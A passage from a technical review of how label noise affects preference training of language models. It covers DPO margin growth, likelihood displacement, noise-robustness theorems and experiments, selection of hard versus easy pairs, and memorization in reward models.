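The result also applies to flipped pairs, so a sufficiently flexible model trained for long enough becomes as certain of the wrong labels as of the right ones.

This is consistent with the finite optimum of 1.39 because the two results describe models of different flexibility. A model that can use only the shared direction has to fit one margin to all 1,000 pairs, 800 of which are labeled one way and 200 the other. If the model can fit each pair separately, each margin depends on a single label, and no opposing label keeps it finite. Memorization is the shift from fitting the pairs together to fitting them separately. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against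 confusing a single person's label with a preference that everyone shares. Only a preference that everyone shares justifies an infinite margin, and distinguishing it from one person's label takes more labels for the same pair.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the speed of this growth when a pair has one consistent label. In terms of the margin, and with $t$ for training time, it is

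$$e^m + m = \beta^2 t + C$$

where $C$ depends on the starting margin. Growth slows down because the pair's weight shrinks. Once the margin is large, training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to it.

If each pair responds only to its own gradient after the balance point, the same formula implies that flipped pairs gain on correct ones. While a flipped pair climbs from −1.39 to 0, a correct pair climbs from 1.39 to 1.75. When the flipped pair reaches 1.39, the correct pair is at about 2.27. The gap narrows from 2.78 to 0.88, but the flipped pair doesn't overtake the correct one.

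Under the DPO loss, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses can grow without bound. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this as one reason for developing Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss with a finite target margin. On a flipped pair, though, that target still favors the wrong response.

### A positive margin can leave the ranking unchanged

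The margin measures only change relative to the reference model, so it doesn't show which response the trained model is more likely to produce. Suppose that in a flipped pair the better response, labeled rejected, starts at a log-probability of −40, and the worse one, labeled chosen, starts at −60. Training moves them to −50 and −56. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times (4 + 10) = 1.4$, so by this measure the model gives the wrong label a probability of 80%, even though the better response is still about 400 times as likely as the worse one.

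Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if the reference model's log-probability is higher by $c$ for the rejected response than for the chosen one, the trained model ranks the chosen response at least as high only when the loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the example $c$ is 20, so the loss has to fall to 0.13. If $c$ were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007.

Preference-trained models often fail to rank the chosen response above the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested several public models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on common preference datasets. Most ranked the chosen response higher in fewer than 60% of pairs. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, four of them did so for only 40–42% of pairs. Chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their total probability, but correcting for length raised the figures only to 53–54%.

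The team also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on HH-RLHF for five epochs. When the validation loss was lowest, training had changed the ranking of fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked against the label. The loss had kept falling mostly because the margins grew on pairs that the model ranked as labeled. Some of the unchanged rankings may have been correct, since HH-RLHF contains pairs with flipped labels, but there are too few of those to explain the result.

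A test of memorization in DPO therefore has to specify whether it measures the margin or which response is more probable. The margin on a flipped pair can go from negative to positive, which counts as memorization, while the same response remains more probable. So the low ranking accuracy of preference-trained models is not evidence that they resist wrong labels.

### How both responses can become less likely

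A margin can grow in three ways, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, distinguish: both responses become more likely, both become less likely, or only the rejected one loses probability. Which one occurs depends on how much the two gradients overlap. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. For small steps on a single pair, DPO changes these log-probabilities at the rates

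$$\beta\sigma(-m)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\sigma(-m)\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The two responses answer the same prompt and often share wording, so their gradients usually point in similar directions. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.5 and their inner product is 1.2. Leaving out the common weight, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and that of the rejected one by $1.2 - 2.25 = -1.05$. Both responses become less likely, but the margin grows by 0.85 because the rejected one's log-probability falls further.

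Swapping the label reverses both signs. The worse response then gains 1.05 and the better one gains 0.2, so a wrong label can make the better response more likely even though the label marks it as rejected.

The drops in probability can be large. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small Pythia model on HH-RLHF and found that the average log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones. The gap between them grew by 14.45, although the chosen responses had become about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, more than that of the rejected ones, while the model's own most likely outputs gained probability.

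*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of the chosen response "likelihood displacement" and demonstrates it with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, and the difference between their representations can point toward an unrelated or even opposite word. In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses the model represented most similarly prevented this drop.

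These effects can occur with correct labels too, so the margin is a poor guide to what the model will write in either case. A response with a log-probability of −40 has about a 4 in a billion billion chance of appearing word for word, so the model will almost never write either response in the earlier example. Memorizing a flipped label affects the model's output only if the change carries over to responses it does write. If the features involved are specific to one pair, the effect on output could be close to zero.

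For the same reason, a large margin does not guarantee good output. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for tool-using agents. For selecting among the trained models, the margin was less informative than whether the chosen responses were more likely under the trained model than under the reference model.

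Chen, Malladi and colleagues used a GPT-4-based judge to track the quality of generated text during a single epoch of DPO. At first the win rate and the share of correctly ranked pairs rose together. As the model moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell, while the ranking and the loss on test data kept improving. This over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting because the test loss was still falling. A late drop in win rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized wrong labels. Comparing training runs of the same model on the same pairs at different noise rates would give stronger evidence.

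## How much label noise preference training tolerates

Several teams have trained the same model on the same preference pairs at different noise rates. DPO stays accurate on short, clear-cut answers even when a large share of the labels is flipped, but on open-ended writing, quality starts to fall with the first 10% of flips. A theorem by Im and Li explains the first result, and its assumptions help explain the second.

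### Why the first updates can survive many flips

The theorem covers a simplified task in which every prompt has the same two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and training changes only the last layer, which turns the embedding into an answer. The right answer is "yes" for half of the prompts and "no" for the other half, and the embeddings of each half cluster around a different direction. Each label is wrong with probability ε.

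As with the two clouds of points, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones in the first update. With 1,000 pairs and a noise rate of 10%, 900 pairs are correct and 100 are flipped, a surplus of 800. If this surplus is large compared with the random variation among the embeddings, the model draws almost the same boundary between the clusters as it would from clean labels.

In symbols, the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. The number $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster concentrates around its direction, $2\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The guarantee holds for a training time $t$ of at most

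$$t \le \frac{\sin(\delta)\,\tau}{4\beta^2 D}$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate, $D$ is a bound on the curvature of the loss (1/4 for DPO), and $\delta$ is a small angle by which the boundary may turn after the first update. Doubling the learning rate halves the permitted time, and doubling $\beta$ cuts it to a quarter. Within that time, the guarantee covers noise rates up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

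where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The share of new prompts that the model gets wrong is then, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the exponential is about 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and about one in ten billion at $\gamma = 0.25$.

For loosely concentrated data, the noise limit implies that the number of pairs, $N$, must grow roughly as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is the fraction of correct labels minus the fraction of flipped ones. Its square falls from 0.64 at 10% noise to 0.04 at 40%, so the noisier dataset needs 16 times as many pairs. If 2,000 pairs are enough at 10%, about 32,000 are needed at 40%, or nearer 45,000 once the logarithm is included. Halving $\gamma$ roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

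Im and Li also prove that the error rate rises almost linearly to 50% as the noise rate approaches 50%. Flipping every label would exactly reverse the model's predictions, so the error rates at noise ε and 1 − ε add up to one on average, and the error at 50% noise must be 50%. A model that is still nearly perfect at 40% noise must therefore lose almost half its accuracy by 50% noise.

### How far the guarantee reaches

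The guarantee covers only the very beginning of training. Its formal version requires

$$\frac{\gamma}{5(\gamma+2)} - \cos\varphi - 2\sqrt{\delta} > 0$$

The first term is always below 0.2, so $\delta$ has to be below 0.01. For DPO, this means no margin can grow beyond about 0.01 in the time the theorem covers, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.688 at best. With 20% flipped pairs, the gradients from correct and flipped pairs cancel only at a margin of 1.39. The theorem therefore describes the first steps of early learning, long before flipped pairs could dominate the gradient.

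The same condition requires the two cluster directions to be at least 157° apart. A further condition, $\tan\varphi \le \sqrt{\log N}$, then requires more than 26 billion pairs, far more than any preference dataset contains. Constants in such proofs are often very loose, so the useful part of the theorem is how the requirements scale with noise and concentration, which needs support from experiments.

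### Tests with two possible answers

Im and Li first simulated the setting of the theorem. They trained a linear model with two outputs for 10 epochs on 512-dimensional points, with 100 runs for each combination of noise rate, concentration and dataset size. As the noise rate rose, accuracy fell slowly at first and faster near 50%. Accuracy stayed high over a wider range of noise rates when the clusters were more concentrated or the dataset was larger.

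They then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that a model with a certain trait would or would not agree with. They trained for two epochs at noise rates from 0% to 50%, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. They tested DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC, and averaged the accuracy on held-out statements over 10 runs.

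One trait was a "desire to remove safety precautions" and the other a "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning deals with agents that one cannot interact with. Im and Li measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the two kinds of statements. They compared three models:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
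| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy began to decline steadily at a higher noise rate on the trait that was better separated in the models' embeddings. On both traits, models with better separation were more robust, with the instruction-tuned model the most robust and the smaller model the least. Beyond a certain degree of separation, robustness improved only slightly. The amount of noise a dataset can tolerate therefore depends on the model as well as the labels, because a distinction that is obvious to people may be weak in a model's embeddings.

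These results follow the predicted pattern even though the data don't meet the formal conditions. The embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B have an average length of about 140. If the separations are on the same scale, the two average directions are about 2° apart for the first trait and 8° for the second, far below 157°. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from three related models and two traits, in a task where one rule decides every answer.

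### Noise sweeps on open-ended writing

In ordinary preference data, each pair contains two different texts, and one may be better than the other for many reasons. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and trained for two epochs with standard DPO, using three random seeds per setting. A separate reward model then compared these models' responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO models trained without added flips.

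| Added flips | Win rate against clean-label DPO | Accuracy on clean test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 65.3% |

The win rate fell at every step, while accuracy hardly moved. Modified training methods, including the team's own, avoided the fall in win rate.

Accuracy held up nearly as well in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which reports DPO results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. Accuracy was 63.3% without added label flips, 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped and 57.0% with 40%. Flips that depended on response length did much more harm. Errors in the test labels would make the measured decline smaller than the true one. If 20% of the test labels were wrong, a true drop of 10 points would be measured as 6.

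The meaning of a win rate depends on its baseline. For Luo and colleagues, 50% means as good as DPO on clean labels, so 34.5% does not imply that training made the model worse than before. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared against the starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge. They tested DPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They also trained reward models on the same data and used each one to pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model. The columns give the share of added flips.

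| Model and data | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | Reward model, 0% | Reward model, 20% | Reward model, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

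Even with 40% added flips, DPO still improved on the starting model in all four cases, but one of the reward models picked responses that lost to the starting model's ordinary responses more often than they won. In every row, and for both methods, raising the added noise from 20% to 40% hurt performance more than raising it from 0% to 20%. The total noise rate is higher than the added rate because the datasets already contain errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, adding 20% flips brings the total to 32%, and adding 40% brings it to 44%, close to the 50% at which the labels carry no information.

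Gao and colleagues found the same accelerating decline in earlier experiments, in which they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They used a larger reward model as the ground truth to label the pairs and judge the results, so they knew the exact noise rate. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model at 45% noise and made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

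Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference between uniform flips and errors concentrated in close pairs at the same noise rate. This fits a second theorem by Im and Li, which extends their guarantee to such errors with small corrections. A larger $\beta$ did not reduce the damage, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the results worse.

The effect of noise on reward models also depends on how strongly their scores are optimized. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models in place of human labelers and trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels flipped. Each reward model was then used to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large pools, up to about a thousand responses. With 25% or more of the labels flipped, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the pool grew. This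 over-optimization did not appear at the two lower rates. A larger pool makes it more likely that the top-scoring response ranks first because of an error in the reward model, so a noise rate that does little harm with four candidates may do a lot of harm with a thousand.

### Why the two pictures differ

Separability explains part of the difference. In the persona tests, a single distinction decides every answer, so all the correct labels reinforce the same direction. Preferences between longer texts depend on accuracy, tone, completeness and many other qualities. Fewer pairs provide evidence about each quality, and in many pairs the two responses differ little. By the theorem's reasoning, such data need far more examples to tolerate the same noise rate.

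The choice of measure matters at least as much, since the models of Luo and colleagues were robust to noise when measured by accuracy but not when measured by win rate. Accuracy depends only on whether a margin is positive, and random flips shrink the optimal margin without changing its sign. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed this by training a reward model on many noisy labels for a single pair. The model's probability for the better response settled near 80% with 20% of labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped, and accuracy counts both as correct. But a model with smaller margins has usually changed less during training, so it writes more like the original model.

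Luo and colleagues separated the two effects in simulations. They fitted a linear preference model to randomly flipped labels and measured the error in its direction, which determines which response it favors, and the error in all its parameters, which also reflects how strongly it favors that response. Averaged over noise rates from 10% to 40%, the direction from the DPO loss was off by about 22°, and the methods designed for noisy labels did no better than 21°. A fit to the correct labels was off by only 9°. The best of the noisy-label methods reduced the error in all parameters from DPO's 0.63 to below 0.40. The random flips had therefore shrunk the preferences and made the direction less precise, but had not pulled it toward a particular wrong answer.

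Training length is only a partial explanation. The theorem covers shorter training than any of the experiments, which presumably go far beyond margins of 0.01. But the experiments do not clearly differ from each other in length, since the persona models and those of Luo and colleagues were both trained for two epochs, although with different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and numbers of pairs.

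### Why a fall in quality is not proof of memorization

Label noise can lower quality even when the model does not memorize the flipped pairs. In the theorem's setting, training stops before any margin exceeds about 0.01, so the model has hardly fitted any individual label. Its error rate on new prompts still rises to 50% as the noise rate approaches one half, because the flipped labels cancel the correct ones and random variation determines what remains.

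Cancellation could also explain most of the decline that Luo and colleagues measured. If each flipped pair cancels one correct pair, a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of each epoch remains effective. Two epochs with 30% flips then amount to 0.8 epochs of clean training, the same as one epoch with 10% flips. Luo and colleagues also report win rates after one epoch against the same two-epoch baseline, so we can roughly check this equivalence.

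| Training run | Effective clean epochs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 30% flips | 0.4 | 26.4% |
| 1 epoch, 20% flips | 0.6 | 30.1% |
| 1 epoch, 10% flips | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| 2 epochs, 30% flips | 0.8 | 34.5% |
| 1 epoch, no flips | 1.0 | 37.8% |
| 2 epochs, 20% flips | 1.2 | 41.7% |
| 2 epochs, 10% flips | 1.6 | 45.9% |
| 2 epochs, no flips | 2.0 | 50.0% |

The win rate rises consistently with the number of effective epochs, and the two runs with 0.8 effective epochs differ by less than one point. This suggests that the models trained on flipped labels were mostly undertrained. The low $\beta$ of 0.01 makes this plausible, because a margin of 1 would require the log-probabilities of the two responses to move apart by 100. Most pairs therefore probably stayed close to their starting weight, and flipped pairs could cancel correct ones almost one for one. However, the evidence is limited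 to eight results from one small model, and the calculation doesn't account for changes in the learning rate during training.

Undertraining can't explain every result. Picking the best of 20 responses depends only on the order of their scores, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor wouldn't change the pick. But the reward models of Wang, Liu and colleagues made worse picks as the noise rate rose, so their rankings had deteriorated. Either memorized labels or a less precise estimate of what people prefer could cause this, and win rates alone aren't enough to tell which did.

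Further training could help distinguish these explanations. It should recover much of the lost quality if flipped labels merely cancel part of the training signal, but if the model is memorizing wrong labels in a way that affects its responses, those responses should get worse. A more direct test is to measure counterfactual memorization of the flipped pairs themselves.

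## Which preference pairs are learned early, learned late or memorized

Finding out which pairs a model has memorized requires measurements on individual pairs, both from models that trained on them and from models that didn't. Win rates and test accuracy can't show this because they summarize a whole dataset. One study has measured DPO models on pairs they never trained on, and another has measured reward models both on pairs they trained on and on pairs they didn't. Both studies used datasets with their original labels, so nobody knows exactly which pairs are flipped.

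### The order in which DPO learns pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its margin stays above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,s : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > s\,\}$$

Here $m_t$ is the margin at step $t$. The threshold $\delta$ is 0.4, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 60%. Suppose a pair's margin is 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Judging only by these five points, its learned step is 300, because the margin rose above 0.4 at step 200 but fell below it at step 300, and stayed above it after that.

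The team calculated learned steps only for pairs outside the training set. A pair's learned step therefore marks when the model has learned enough from other pairs to agree with that pair's label, rather than when it memorizes the pair. A pair with a flipped label should have a very late learned step, or none.

Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether models learn preference pairs in a stable order. They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different samples of UltraFeedback, and followed the same 300 held-out pairs in all 40 runs. The step at which a pair was learned ranged from 1 to 948, and the order was very consistent across runs.

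Calculating learned steps takes a lot of compute because the model has to be evaluated after every update. The team therefore tested held-out loss as a substitute that takes less compute. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and recorded its DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. In all four models, the average held-out loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93.

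The held-out loss measures one of the two quantities compared in counterfactual memorization, the probability that models assign to a label they haven't trained on. A loss of 1.2, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 30%. Pairs with a high held-out loss are therefore the ones that a model can fit only by memorizing.

### What the hard pairs cost

Gao, Li and colleagues call the pairs with the highest held-out loss difficult, and found that training on them made models worse. They trained four models for one epoch on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset from the company Argilla. Each model trained on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs sorted from easy to difficult, or only the easiest 50–60%. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Sorting the easy pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference, so most of the gain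 came from leaving out the difficult ones.

They turned this into a method, Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 models on two public benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
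| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

Dropping half the data lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 30.4% with standard DPO to 14.5% with Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the missing hard pairs, many of which involve math, so some hard pairs are evidently useful for training.

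### Are the hard pairs mislabeled?

Gao, Li and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, which should have turned them into good training data if most were mislabeled. Performance fell just as before, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause.

The test does not rule out a large minority of mislabeled pairs in the group, because swapping all of the group's labels also corrupts the correct ones. If 30% of the labels in the hardest 40% of pairs are wrong, that is 12% of the dataset. After the swap, 70% of the group's labels are wrong, or 28% of the dataset. Swapping can only help if more than half of the group was mislabeled.

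Better evidence comes from a more selective correction, in which the team swapped only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM, a strong reward model, judged wrong. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama, far less than when the team dropped the hard pairs. ArmoRM makes mistakes too, but if flipped labels were the whole problem, correcting many of them should have helped more.

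Two other explanations for the decline also failed. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed it. Mixing random pairs into the sorted data didn't help either, which counts against the idea that models forget the easy pairs when the data change abruptly.

The team's explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the sorted Argilla data, with ten runs per size, and fitted a curve to the win rates. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The later peaks may mean that many of the extra pairs had correct labels and were too hard only for the smaller models. Larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better. In Im and Li's persona tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model withstood more flipped labels than a 3-billion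 one. Repeating the experiment on data with verified labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

The pairs themselves suggest that both explanations are partly right. Gao, Li and colleagues print three Argilla pairs from each of three levels of difficulty:

- In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is a plain answer and the rejected one is full of baby talk and giggling.
- Around the point where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding. One asks for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.
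- Among the hardest pairs, at least two labels look wrong. One prompt asks only for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the coast at length.

Nine examples are too few to establish proportions, but they fit the account of early learning. The model learns from the easy pairs to prefer plain answers to gushing ones, and then prefers the plain answer even in the few pairs whose labels favor the gushing one. A high held-out loss can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the task is too hard for the model.

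These runs lasted a single epoch, so the damage did not require repeated passes over the same pairs. The more likely cause is that a pair gets more weight when the model's ranking contradicts its label. In a sorted run, the last updates come almost entirely from such pairs, with few easy ones to balance them.

### Studies in which hard pairs help

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite selection. They score each pair with a model that has already had preference training, keep the 10% with the smallest margins, and train a different model on them. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO.

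| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest margins, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training on a random tenth of the data works about as well as training on the full dataset, so much of the saving comes from redundancy in the data. Choosing the pairs with small margins instead improves the result by about one point over random selection.

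The argument for the method is that pairs with small margins have large gradients, so the model can learn more from them. Qi and colleagues show that the gradient weight is largest at a margin of zero, but this holds only if negative margins are excluded. Their ranking includes negative margins and puts the most negative first, so selection starts with the pairs whose labels the scoring model contradicts most strongly, and a flipped pair is likely to be among them.

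One of their results suggests that this does harm. They trained reward models on selections of different sizes from SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, and tested them on RewardBench. Accuracy was 70.6% with the 10% of pairs that had the smallest margins, but only 62.8% with the smallest 5%, about 19,000 pairs. A random sample of fewer than 8,000 pairs from Skywork gave 71.9%, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Too many of the most strongly contradicted pairs may be mislabeled, but the team did not check them.

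In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs but train on them with a different loss. UltraFeedback's labels come from language models' ratings of each response, and Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if its two ratings are less than 0.5 apart. Their method, MixDPO, first uses DPO on the other pairs, then trains on the 7,387 difficult ones with the ordinary supervised loss, which makes the chosen response more likely and doesn't use the rejected one.

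On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% with DPO and 14.4% with MixDPO. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than DPO, scoring 16.6% against 20.4%. MixDPO also worked only when the supervised loss was used on a small share of the pairs. When Pang and colleagues used it on about half of them, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

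Supervised training probably suits these pairs because it doesn't depend on the comparison. If two responses are about equally good, either is reasonable to imitate, so it hardly matters which is labeled "chosen". The supervised loss also avoids the drop in the chosen response's probability that DPO can cause when two responses are similar.

Pang and colleagues also tested Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B, where it raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 9.4% to 8.9%. Longer answers explain much of the apparent gain from dropping hard pairs in that test. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses, although their own length-controlled results also improved.

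### What would reconcile the results

The three teams disagree less than they seem to, because they use "hard" for different pairs.

| Study | A pair is hard if | Clearly flipped pair | Ambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues | models trained on other pairs have a high loss on it | Among the hardest | Harder than most |
| Qi and colleagues | an already trained model gives it a small or negative margin | Among the hardest | Hard |
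| Pang and colleagues | its two ratings are close | Can look easy | Among the hardest |

The last row differs because the ratings determine the label. If the rater confidently prefers the worse response, the ratings are far apart and the pair looks easy. MixDPO's success with close ratings is therefore weak evidence about flipped pairs.

The amount of data also matters. Qi and colleagues compare selections of 10% of the data, while Gao, Li and colleagues keep at least half. The easiest tenth of a dataset may repeat a few obvious lessons, such as avoiding baby talk, and Gao, Li and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs hurts. The hardest tenth could be the better choice when training on few pairs, even if the hardest half is harmful in a full run.

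*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* criticizes selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone.

The 2025 paper points out that a pair's usefulness also depends on the model, the training settings and the objective. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) applies this idea in a score that uses a separate reward model to estimate how much a model could still improve by learning from a pair. The reward model could help separate difficult pairs from those with flipped labels. The model being trained may rank the responses in both kinds of pair opposite to their labels, but a good reward model should match the label only when it is correct.

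A direct test would start from a dataset with verified labels and flip a known share of them. Researchers could then sort the same pairs by all three measures, count the flipped, ambiguous and demanding pairs at each level, and train the same model on each group with both losses. If the capacity explanation is right, larger models should benefit from demanding pairs with correct labels, but no model should benefit from flipped pairs.

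In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), flipping 20% of the labels lowered standard DPO's score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, by 0.47 points. Training from easy to hard pairs reduced the drop to 0.30 points. The difference is small, and MT-Bench doesn't measure whether the model agreed with fewer of the flipped labels.

### What reward models memorize

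The held-out loss covers only models that haven't seen a pair. Verhoeven and colleagues also measured what happens when the pair is in the training data. They trained 25 reward models, each with 1 billion parameters, for three epochs on each of two human preference datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, with all responses written by the same model.

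The models gave most pairs' recorded labels a high probability whether or not the pairs were in the training data. Strongly memorized pairs were rare. To find out what distinguished them, the team trained a small network to predict each pair's memorization score from features such as response length, tone and the user's background. These features explained about a third of the variation in the scores on Community Alignment and 39% on PRISM.

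One of the strongest predictors of memorization was how much the user preferred the chosen response. PRISM users rated every response from 1 to 100. When the ratings were far apart, models trained on the pair agreed with its label much more strongly. Models not trained on it did hardly any better than on other pairs, except when the difference was extreme. This suggests that the pairs people found easy to label weren't especially easy for the models. Verhoeven and colleagues call memorizing these pairs a misallocation, because they think a reward model should learn the obvious cases as general rules and save memorization for the subtle ones.

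The training loss may have contributed to this result. For PRISM, it included a term based on the difference in ratings, following a recipe from Llama 2. In the usual version, a pair with the strongest stated preference needs a score difference one point larger than a pair with the weakest to reach the same loss. A difference of 2 instead of 1 raises the probability of the label from 73% to 88%, so the loss pushes models to fit pairs with strong preferences more closely. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and strength of preference was still the best predictor. But the team had to estimate that strength from prompts that several users had answered, and users received a ready-made opening prompt only about 2% of the time.

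The other main predictors were shortcuts:

- **Which model wrote the response.** On PRISM, the reward models learned which language models people usually preferred and recognized their style. They had to memorize pairs in which a user chose the response from a less popular model.
- **Length and complexity.** The reward models favored longer, more complex responses. The most strongly memorized PRISM pairs often had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word.
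- **Refusals.** The reward models readily learned to favor responses that did what the user asked, but they had to memorize cases in which the user preferred a refusal.
- **How the users were recruited.** On Community Alignment, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom came from a second wave of recruitment.

A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. However, the scores for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was left out of only five of the 25 main runs on its dataset. The features are associated with whether a pair is learned early, learned late or memorized, but they have not been shown to cause it.

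### Why memorized doesn't mean wrong

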